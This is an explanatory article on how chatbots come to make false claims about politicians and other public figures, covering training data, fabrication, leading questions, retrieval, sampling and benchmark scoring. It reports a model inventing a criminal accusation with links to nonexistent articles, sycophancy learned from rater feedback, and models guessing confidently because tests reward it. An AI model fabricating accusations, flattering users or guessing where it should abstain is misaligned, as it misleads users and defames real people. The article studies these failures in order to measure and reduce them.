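# False claims about public figures in language model answers: training data, fabrication or prompting

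## How a false claim can enter a chatbot's answer

When a user asked Google's language model Gemma whether anyone had accused US Senator Marsha Blackburn of a serious crime, the model produced a false accusation with links to news articles that do not exist, according to a letter Blackburn (2025) sent Google.

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude combines a language model with other components, including instructions from the company that runs it and often a search engine. When a chatbot makes a false statement about a politician or an activist, people usually offer one of three explanations: the model learned the falsehood from its training text, the model made it up, or the user led the chatbot to say it. The falsehood may also come from a web page that the chatbot fetched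 or from the operator's hidden instructions. The answer can read exactly the same in all five cases, so it helps to know how a chatbot produces one.

### From training text to answer

The process starts with the corpus, the text from which a model learns to predict the next word. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of this text comes from the web, and it ends at August 2024. Google's model card for the family, *gemma-3-270m*, lists filters for illegal material, personal information, quality and safety, but none of them tests whether a statement is true.

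A model can pick up falsehoods by learning its corpus well. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives the example of Thomas Edison as sole inventor of the light bulb, an error common enough in print that a model will repeat it with confidence. The survey also lists sources that contradict each other and facts that have gone out of date. For example, a corpus that ends in August may include a politician's indictment that spring but not the acquittal that autumn.

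*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a model trained on error-free text would make some errors. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday cannot work it out from others, though it can still produce a plausible date. The largest Gemma 3 model answers only 10% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, and Google warns in its model card that such models "are not knowledge bases".

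Developers then train the model further on example conversations and feedback. For the feedback, they usually have people rate answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some of the feedback is now automated. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later and larger model family, describes using the model itself to help with quality control and other models to generate rewards.

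This stage can teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Feedback can also teach a model sycophancy, which Alansari and Luqman describe as a tendency towards answers that raters will approve of, whether or not they are accurate.

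After training, the model's weights (the numbers it learned) stay fixed while it answers, and the remaining influence comes from the text it is given. This text usually begins with the operator's system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see. The prompt might contain a false statement about a person, or tell the chatbot to answer every question firmly. The provider also chooses the model version and the search tool, and can change either without notice. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, and identified three changes in the services that shifted the answers with little or no sign on the screen. Those answers were scores for government policies, but a change that affected factual claims would be no easier for a user to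 see.

Many chatbots next use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents and give them to the model along with the question. These sources can supply facts that the corpus lacks, but they can also contain a hoax or an old accusation without its correction, and they may contradict each other.

The user's own wording can also influence the answer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models shifted their political answers strongly when a user stated a political preference. Premises built into a question also shifted the answers, and in eight of the ten models this effect was larger in free text than in multiple choice. Users can also sway answers to questions that have a definite right answer. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers asked a model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer, and collected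 the cases in which the model dropped its original answer to agree.

A chatbot can also make a false claim by guessing what a vague question means. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on factual questions with the subject removed, so that nobody could tell whom or what the question was about. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, less accurately than usual and with no warning in their wording. Someone who asks about a politician by a common surname may get an answer about somebody else.

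### Why the same question gets different answers

With all this text in place, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick is normally a weighted random draw, which engineers call sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours the likeliest candidates. If the model gives token w the probability p(w), the adjusted probability is

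p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. Suppose an answer about a politician can go one of two ways at some point, and the model gives 60% to the true continuation and 40% to the false one. At T = 1 the false one appears in 40% of answers. At T = 0.5 it appears in about 31%. At T = 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, it never appears. But if the false continuation has the 60%, T = 0 produces it every time.

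This explains why two surveys appear to disagree. Alansari and Luqman treat low randomness as a protection against false statements, while Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, warn that a low temperature can make errors worse. Which survey is right depends on whether the model's most probable continuation is true.

Each sampled word also shapes everything after it. Lamba and colleagues describe a biography in which the model picks "doctor" instead of the correct "lawyer" and then writes a medical career to match. Similarly, once the answer to a question about an accusation begins with "Yes", the most plausible continuation is a date, a place and an accuser.

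Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A screenshot shows only one of the many answers a chatbot could give to the same question. If a false claim appears in 5% of those answers, a tester who asks once will probably miss it, while one who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^50, if the draws are independent). Failing to reproduce a reported falsehood on the first try is therefore weak evidence against the report. At the same 5% rate, if a million people ask the question, about 50,000 of them will read the false claim.

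How much a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary depends on the task. In a 2024 audit that Vasilyev cites, Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. When they repeated the prompts, the answers differed in accuracy for up to 53% of them. Answers varied far less in Vasilyev's own tests, in which 2026 models scored policies. Two runs on the same day disagreed about whether a policy did good or harm in under 4% of cases, and in under 1% for the Claude models.

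Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remainder mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

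*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro gave different answers on different dates to one question about news on Joe Biden, at temperature zero and without web access. The researchers called the variation poorly understood, but ruled out randomness inside the model because the temperature was zero. Given what Thinking Machines found, that conclusion seems premature, and server load is still a possible cause.

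### The causes and how they combine

The stages suggest five causes. A *learned falsehood* is a false claim that the model repeats from its training corpus. A *fabrication* is a false claim that the model produces although no training text, search result or prompt supplied it. *Steering* is wording by the user that, intentionally or not, makes a false answer more likely. A common form is a leading question, which assumes a false claim is true. Adversarial prompting is deliberate steering to obtain a false or forbidden answer. The other two causes are *retrieved text*, when a page the chatbot fetched contained the claim, and the *operator's instructions*, when the system prompt contained the claim or pushed the model towards it.

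The more familiar word, hallucination, blurs these distinctions. Kalai and colleagues use it for any plausible falsehood, including learned ones. They note that another common definition covers only output that is not grounded in the training data or prompt, which excludes learned falsehoods. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) checked papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. "The model hallucinated" may therefore mean that the model made something up or just that it was wrong.

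A model may fabricate a claim even when it has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the scientist who matched a full description. Many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered questions about each relevant fact separately.

A false claim can have more than one cause. In an invented example, a mayor named Ilse Varnholt left the board of a hospital charity in April, when her term ended. Nothing was stolen from the charity, though the local paper reported a theft at a museum that spring. A user asks a chatbot why Varnholt left the charity "after the theft". The chatbot replies that she stepped down in April over a missing 40,000 euros, and cites an article in the local paper. The theft at the charity came from the user's leading question, and the chatbot fabricated the sum and the article.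 Her departure, the month and the newspaper's name came from real news in the training data, so the answer looks sound to anyone who checks only those details.

It makes more sense to look for the cause of each claim in this answer than for a single cause of the whole answer. Lamba and colleagues similarly conclude from the research literature that hallucinations rarely arise from a single mechanism. The same claim can also have a different cause when it appears in a later answer. If someone posts the Varnholt answer online, another chatbot may retrieve it next week, and a future model may learn it from its training data.

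### What makes a public figure contested

A contested public figure is someone about whom much has been written, including both accusations and denials, and much of it hostile or partisan. Calling someone contested doesn't imply that the accusations are true or false. Some are true, so a chatbot that denied all of them would also make false statements.

Public figures pose a particular problem for language models, which learn from patterns of words. An article that refutes an accusation has to repeat it, so the person's name and the alleged offence appear together in attacks, denials and fact-checks alike. Coverage is also uneven. There may be thousands of pages about a senator's latest quarrel and almost none about an early local campaign, so a model may learn false claims about the quarrel and fabricate details about the campaign.

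Partisan text is a small share of a training corpus but still a large amount of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled open corpora and classed about 5.4% of the documents used in initial training as politically engaged. Both sides were well represented, though left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.5 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with those of the resulting models. These figures measure opinion, and a document's slant does not establish whether it is accurate, so the ratio does not show which side's politicians attract more false claims.

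Language also affects how a model describes public figures. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared models' descriptions of prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral assessments differed between models from different regions, and within the same model when the language changed.

### Why the cause matters

Blackburn asked Google whether the Gemma answer came from "training data, fine-tuning, or inference-layer behavior". The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

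| Cause | What would help | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | Correct or filter the corpus, or train the model on the correction | The model's developer |
| Fabrication | Train the model to abstain, and stop rewarding guesses | The model's developer |
| Steering | Train the model to challenge false premises; ask neutral questions | The developer and the user |
| Retrieved text | Choose better sources; correct or remove the page | The operator, the search provider and the page's publisher |
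| Operator's instructions | Rewrite the system prompt | The operator |

Google's developers added examples of hedging and refusal to Gemma 3's later training, and the model's scores on factuality tests improved. This is a sensible way to reduce fabrication, but it would probably help less with a falsehood that is common in the training data, because the model is less likely to hedge when repeating it. Filtering the training data can remove such falsehoods, but it would not stop fabrication, since Kalai and colleagues proved that models still make errors when trained on error-free data.

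Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer and the operator are different companies. Anyone can download Gemma's weights and build a product on them. Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, its website for developers, but in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Blackburn's office objected that other developers were still running their own copies. Each of those copies would share a fault in the weights, whereas a product's operator can fix a fault in its system prompt or search tool without changing the model.

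## Deciding what is false and measuring how often models say it

An investigator has to establish that a claim is false before looking for its cause. This is easy for a birth date but much harder for many claims about contested figures. Counting every hostile statement as an error will exaggerate the problem, but checking only dates and job titles will miss the accusations that people complain about.

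### Four kinds of disputed statement

Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, left a hospital charity's board in April. The claim "Varnholt left the charity over a theft" is *contradicted by the record*, because the charity's minutes show that she left when her term ended, and there was no theft. For real politicians, the record includes sources such as court files, votes and election results. It changes over time, so "The senator faces charges" stops being true on the day a judge dismisses the charges.

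Other statements are *alleged but unproved*. Suppose a former colleague says that Varnholt padded her expenses, Varnholt denies it, and nobody has investigated. A chatbot goes beyond the evidence if it states as fact either that she padded her expenses or that she didn't. An accurate answer says who made the allegation and that she denies it. It is usually easier to establish whether someone made an accusation than whether the accusation is true. In her letter complaining about Gemma, Senator Blackburn said that nobody had ever made the accusation the model described.

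A statement can also be *true but misleading*. "Varnholt left the charity in the same spring as a theft" is accurate, since thieves robbed a museum that spring, but most readers will conclude that she was involved in the theft. A grader can write down the implied claim and check that too, though graders may disagree about what a sentence implies.

Finally, "Varnholt was a weak mayor" is an *opinion*, and no record can settle it. But opinions often contain factual claims. "Varnholt disgraced the city by robbing a charity" includes the claim that Varnholt robbed a charity, which a grader can check and which is false.

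A right-or-wrong verdict suits only statements that a record can settle. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 studies of fact-checking with language models and warns that such verdicts can hide subtler inaccuracies. Some of the studies use a third label, "inconclusive", which suits unproved allegations. The review also covers older automatic scores that compare an answer's wording with a reference text. These scores work poorly for accusations because "the court convicted her of fraud" and "the court acquitted her of fraud" differ by only one word.

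### Splitting an answer into single facts

Most answers about a person mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed *FActScore* for this problem and tested it on biographies. The method splits a text into short statements, each with one piece of information, checks them against a chosen source (Wikipedia in the original study), and reports the share the source supports.

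Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ilse Varnholt, a former teacher elected mayor in 2019, left a hospital charity's board in April over missing money." Suppose also that Varnholt did win the 2019 election but had worked as an engineer, not a teacher. The chatbot's sentence splits into seven claims.

| Single fact | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| Varnholt is or was a mayor | Yes |
| She used to be a teacher | No |
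| She won election in 2019 | Yes |
| She sat on a hospital charity's board | Yes |
| She left the board in April | Yes |
| Money was missing from the charity | No |
| She left because of the missing money | No |

The sentence scores four out of seven, or 57%. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study happened to score about the same, with Wikipedia supporting about 58% of their facts.

Splitting an answer into separate facts shows exactly which parts are wrong, but the score gives every fact equal weight. The mistake about teaching does Varnholt no harm, while the claim about missing money could end her career. If the chatbot added ten harmless true facts, the score would rise to 14 out of 17, or 82%, even though the accusation remained. The sentence about leaving "in the same spring as a theft" would score 100%, because each separate fact in it is true.

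The choice of source also affects the measured error rate. Wikipedia may have a long article on a senator and two lines on a town councillor, so many true claims about the councillor will count as unsupported. Comparing error rates for famous and obscure politicians against Wikipedia therefore partly measures how much Wikipedia contains about them.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Testers often rely on professional fact-checkers' verdicts to decide whether political claims are true or false. This works best if different fact-checkers would reach the same verdict, and the evidence on whether they do varies by the kind of claim.

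Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, had examined. After allowing for small differences between the two rating scales, they found only one conflicting verdict. Chloe Lim, in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false". The two outlets also seldom checked the same statement.

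These findings are compatible. Much of what Snopes checks is viral rumour, which tends to be plainly false and so is easier to judge than a politician's carefully worded half-truth. The allowance for small differences also removes the disagreements that Lim counted.

A tester can therefore rely on fact-checkers' verdicts for claims they call plainly true or false. Ratings from the middle of the scale are a poor basis for grading, because a chatbot could lose a point for agreeing with one reputable fact-checker over another. It is better to leave those claims out or to grade the chatbot on whether it reports the dispute accurately. The tester should also check the date of each verdict, since new evidence may have made it outdated.

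Even with perfect agreement, fact-checkers' archives would not be a random sample of what people say, because fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent, interesting and suspicious. If an archive holds twice as many false claims about one party's politicians as about the other's, a test built from it will too. The raw number of errors about each party would then be weak evidence about the chatbot.

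### Short questions with one right answer

The best-known tests avoid these difficulties by using only questions with one undisputed answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 of them, including one about the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Counting declined answers separately from wrong ones makes a large difference. In the website post that accompanied their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

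Google later cut the test to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that 18% of the questions concern politics and 20% have a person as the answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro's error rate of more than a quarter does not carry over to everyday questions, because the question-writers deliberately kept questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering favoured ones that were difficult for several newer models. The test also measures how well a model answers without a search engine. Scores are also distorted when a model has been trained on the questions, which Epoch suspects happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a Chinese model.

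Google's main score for the test is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of *attempted* questions that it answers correctly. This kind of average stays low if either number is low. Epoch prefers plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret, but found that some models often decline to answer, which limits their accuracy regardless of how much they know. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

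In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1% among the models it re-ran. This makes the comparison of knowledge fairer, but Epoch's newer scores can't be used to tell whether a model would have admitted that it did not know, which is the behaviour that matters most when the question is about somebody's criminal record.

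### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in their 2025 paper and found that nine reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. They also note that several of the ten use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

Their remedy appears in its final form in *Nature*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and scoring each reply as follows:

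- a correct answer earns 1 point;
- declining earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) Now suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The average score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and would do better to decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining score the same on average. The same holds for any threshold t, because p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) is positive exactly when p exceeds t.

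Applying the different scores to the two small OpenAI models shows how much depends on the choice. These are averages per question, calculated from the percentages above:

| Score | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (no penalty) | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −2.01 | −0.56 |

Under either penalty, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would outscore both models. The comparison is a little unfair, since the questions did not mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalty stated in the question, as it is in many human exams, and call this an open rubric.

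One test on SimpleQA compared the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without telling them the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did adjust. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even when told the rule. They kept answering questions they should have declined, which is a direct measure of overconfidence.

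The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines if they conflict. Going by the published scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, and its correct answers from 71% to 61%, when no rule was stated. Most people asking about a politician would welcome that trade, but a ranking by accuracy would place the model lower. The safeguard is likely to work less well on learned falsehoods, because a model that has learned a common rumour can repeat it both times.

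The formula leaves the choice of threshold open. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the harm: inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the load limit of a lift. By the same reasoning, a false accusation of a crime should have a higher threshold than a wrong birthday. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19 points. But declining to answer also does harm when the accusation is true and voters want to know about it. An honest evaluator would use the same threshold for politicians of every party.

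### When the most accurate model also guesses most

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. A model's net score, from −100 to 100, is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score and Grok 4 had the best accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook both, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, which means the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

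The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It takes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on a test, at 57%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* gives its hallucination rate on the same test as 86%. This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore answered 57 correctly, about 37 wrongly, and about six partially or not at all. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so it was far less likely to give a wrong answer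 when it did not know the right one.

Accuracy has risen since, but models that know more still don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at 68%, with a net score of 46. The difference implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those are roughly 70% of the 32 questions it didn't get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and about five wrong answers per 100. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for somebody worried about false statements, though somebody who wants as many answers as possible might choose Fable 5.1.

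A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate alone doesn't guarantee that it is useful. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to guard against models that have memorised the test. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorisation seems to have had little effect. The subject matter is a larger limitation here, because a model that declines questions about contract law when it should may still answer one about a senator's private life.

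### Tests about people, and tests on real conversations

OpenAI's PersonQA test asks about public figures, using publicly available facts, and measures how often a model's answers are wrong. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report, OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones.

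Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI published results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. About 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers, compared with 22% of o3's.

Testing on real traffic has the great advantage of using questions that people actually ask. It also shows how much the results depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims, so an error rate of 4.5% per claim works out to roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Most of these errors must have been minor, since few answers had a major one. A false accusation would presumably count as major, but the published figures do not separate claims about people from claims about other topics. They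 therefore cannot replace PersonQA's scores, even though they are newer.

Readers also cannot safely combine such figures into a trend. The news site AIgazine, citing the GPT-5.2 system card, reported that 0.8% of that model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. Compared with the earlier chart, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate seems to have fallen to a quarter on one measure and risen by half on the other. A change in the prompts, grading or setup is a much more likely explanation than a change in the model. Only results from the same round of testing can be compared, and in the GPT-5.2 round, that model did better than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures.

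### Political slant is a separate measurement

People who complain about a chatbot's falsehoods often complain about its politics too, but an answer can be slanted without being false. For example, a chatbot that lists every proven scandal of one party's leader and none of the other's may state nothing untrue. If it instead invents one scandal for each leader, it treats them equally but makes two false claims.

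The two large evaluations of late 2025 measured political slant. In October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors. None of these faults is a factual error, although one-sided coverage is similar to the "true but misleading" statements above.

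Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November. It used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as even-handed on 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The test did not measure accuracy, so a model could earn a perfect score with two equally helpful essays full of invented statistics.

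To find out whether a chatbot makes more false claims about one political side, a tester has to count errors about comparable people. For a fair comparison, the tester would match politicians by office, fame and the number of real accusations against them, ask identically worded questions about each, and count false denials as well as false accusations.

The sample must also be large. Suppose a chatbot makes false claims about eight of 100 politicians on the left and 12 of 100 on the right. The gap is four percentage points, and its standard error (the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce) is √(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 4.2 points. A gap this size is no evidence of bias. With 2,000 politicians on each side and the same percentages, the standard error would fall below one point, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

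### Why an error rate does not identify the cause

Chatbots that give false answers equally often can need different remedies. Suppose three chatbots each answer 10% of questions about senators falsely. The first repeats rumours that were common in its training data, the second invents details about senators it knows little about, and the third is reliable unless a question assumes a false claim is true.

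The design of a test can rule out some causes of false answers. SimpleQA asks neutral questions, and when testers switch off web search, retrieved text can't cause errors. A wrong answer then points to either a learned falsehood or a fabrication, but the score does not show which. A wrong date, for example, may be a guess or a mistake copied from the training data. In real ChatGPT traffic with browsing, all five causes can produce false answers.

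Other tests concentrate on one cause of false claims. TruthfulQA's questions cover popular misconceptions, which models may have learned from their training data, while the audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, include prompts worded as if a false claim were true. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other, so an average of its scores would not show how it did on either. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, which tries to separate errors due to prompts from errors due to the model, also finds no accepted metric that captures every dimension of the problem.

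An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. A chatbot with a false-answer rate of 1% might make a random error about any senator once in 100 attempts, or it might be wrong about one senator every time and always right about the other 99. Random errors suggest guessing, while an error repeated in every answer about the same person is more likely to come from the training data, a web page or the system prompt. To tell these patterns apart, testers have to repeat each question and publish the results for each person.

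## False claims learned from the training data

A chatbot can give the same false answer about a person every time because its model learned the claim from its training text. This can happen even when training works as intended, because training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

### Why training rewards a common falsehood

In the first stage of training, the model is penalized by −ln p at each token in the corpus, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty, which does not depend on whether the text is true.

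Suppose that 100 articles in a corpus explain why Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, left the hospital charity. Seventy correctly give the end of her term as the reason, and 30 wrongly give a theft. If the model assigns a probability p to the theft and the rest to the end of her term, its average penalty is

−0.7 × ln(1 − p) − 0.3 × ln p

The training penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when the model gives the theft a probability of 0.3, the theft's share of the articles. A more truthful model that gave the theft a probability of only 0.01 would have a penalty of 1.39, so training would push it back towards the false claim.

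Real articles word the same false claim in many ways, and a model generalises across these wordings rather than learning only from exact copies of one sentence. Later training on example conversations and feedback can make the model repeat the claim less often. But raters can only mark down a falsehood if they recognise it, and a false rumour about a town mayor is harder to recognise than a famous myth.

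### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

The standard name for such errors, imitative falsehoods, comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which defines them as false answers that are highly likely given the model's training text. The paper contrasts them with failures to learn, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked for 1,241 × 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643, an answer it did not learn from its training text. A model that learned its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but more imitative falsehoods.

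"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests language models on 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "no comment" passed. The researchers therefore also graded whether each answer was informative.

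The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

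This pattern fits learning from text, but there was another possible explanation. The researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so they might have found odd phrasings that confuse large models. Three checks counted against this:

- GPT-Neo/J showed the same pattern, although nobody had used it to select the questions.
- When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.
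- Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores.

As the mirror example suggests, small models may have scored well just because their answers said so little. A multiple-choice version of the test largely avoids this problem by scoring the probabilities a model gives to fixed true and false answers, and larger models did worse on that version too.

The evidence that the models were imitating false claims in their training text was strong but indirect, because it came from the models' behaviour rather than from a search of that text for each misconception. Lin and her co-authors also accepted that they could not rule out the models having some other weakness related to the questions' meaning.

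The finding about size no longer holds. A later post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that larger recent models seem to do better, even before any training on feedback. Models trained on feedback do better still, relative to their general ability. Imitation still causes errors, but a larger model can also learn from its corpus that a popular belief is a myth, because the corpus contains plenty of corrections of famous misconceptions. Feedback can then teach the model to give the correction.

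High scores on the multiple-choice version are also hard to interpret, because they may partly reflect the style of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the questions. The test's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and format. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they compared, was probably close to human performance. But an audit called *judging by the cover* found that six surface features, such as negations, hedging and word count, still help separate true answers from false ones.

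### When the corpus contains both an accusation and a rebuttal

Articles about a contested figure disagree, and the model trains on all of them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a much simpler version of this problem by training small models from scratch on mathematics. In the main experiment, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

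The result depended on whether the errors were consistent. When they were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. When every error followed the same false rule, that share fell to 49%, and models of other sizes did not rate the correct solutions as more likely either. The model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did.

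Krestnikov found the same weakness with ordinary prose. The study replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on, in half of a set of Wikipedia text. Models trained on the mix of true and altered paragraphs did not favour the true ones.

A rumour that 100 websites repeat in the same form resembles the single false rule. If each site invented a different scandal, the claims would be more like the random errors, and the true account would have an advantage. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models were far smaller than those in commercial chatbots and were not trained on feedback. The truth also had a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design, so consistency does not fully explain the results.

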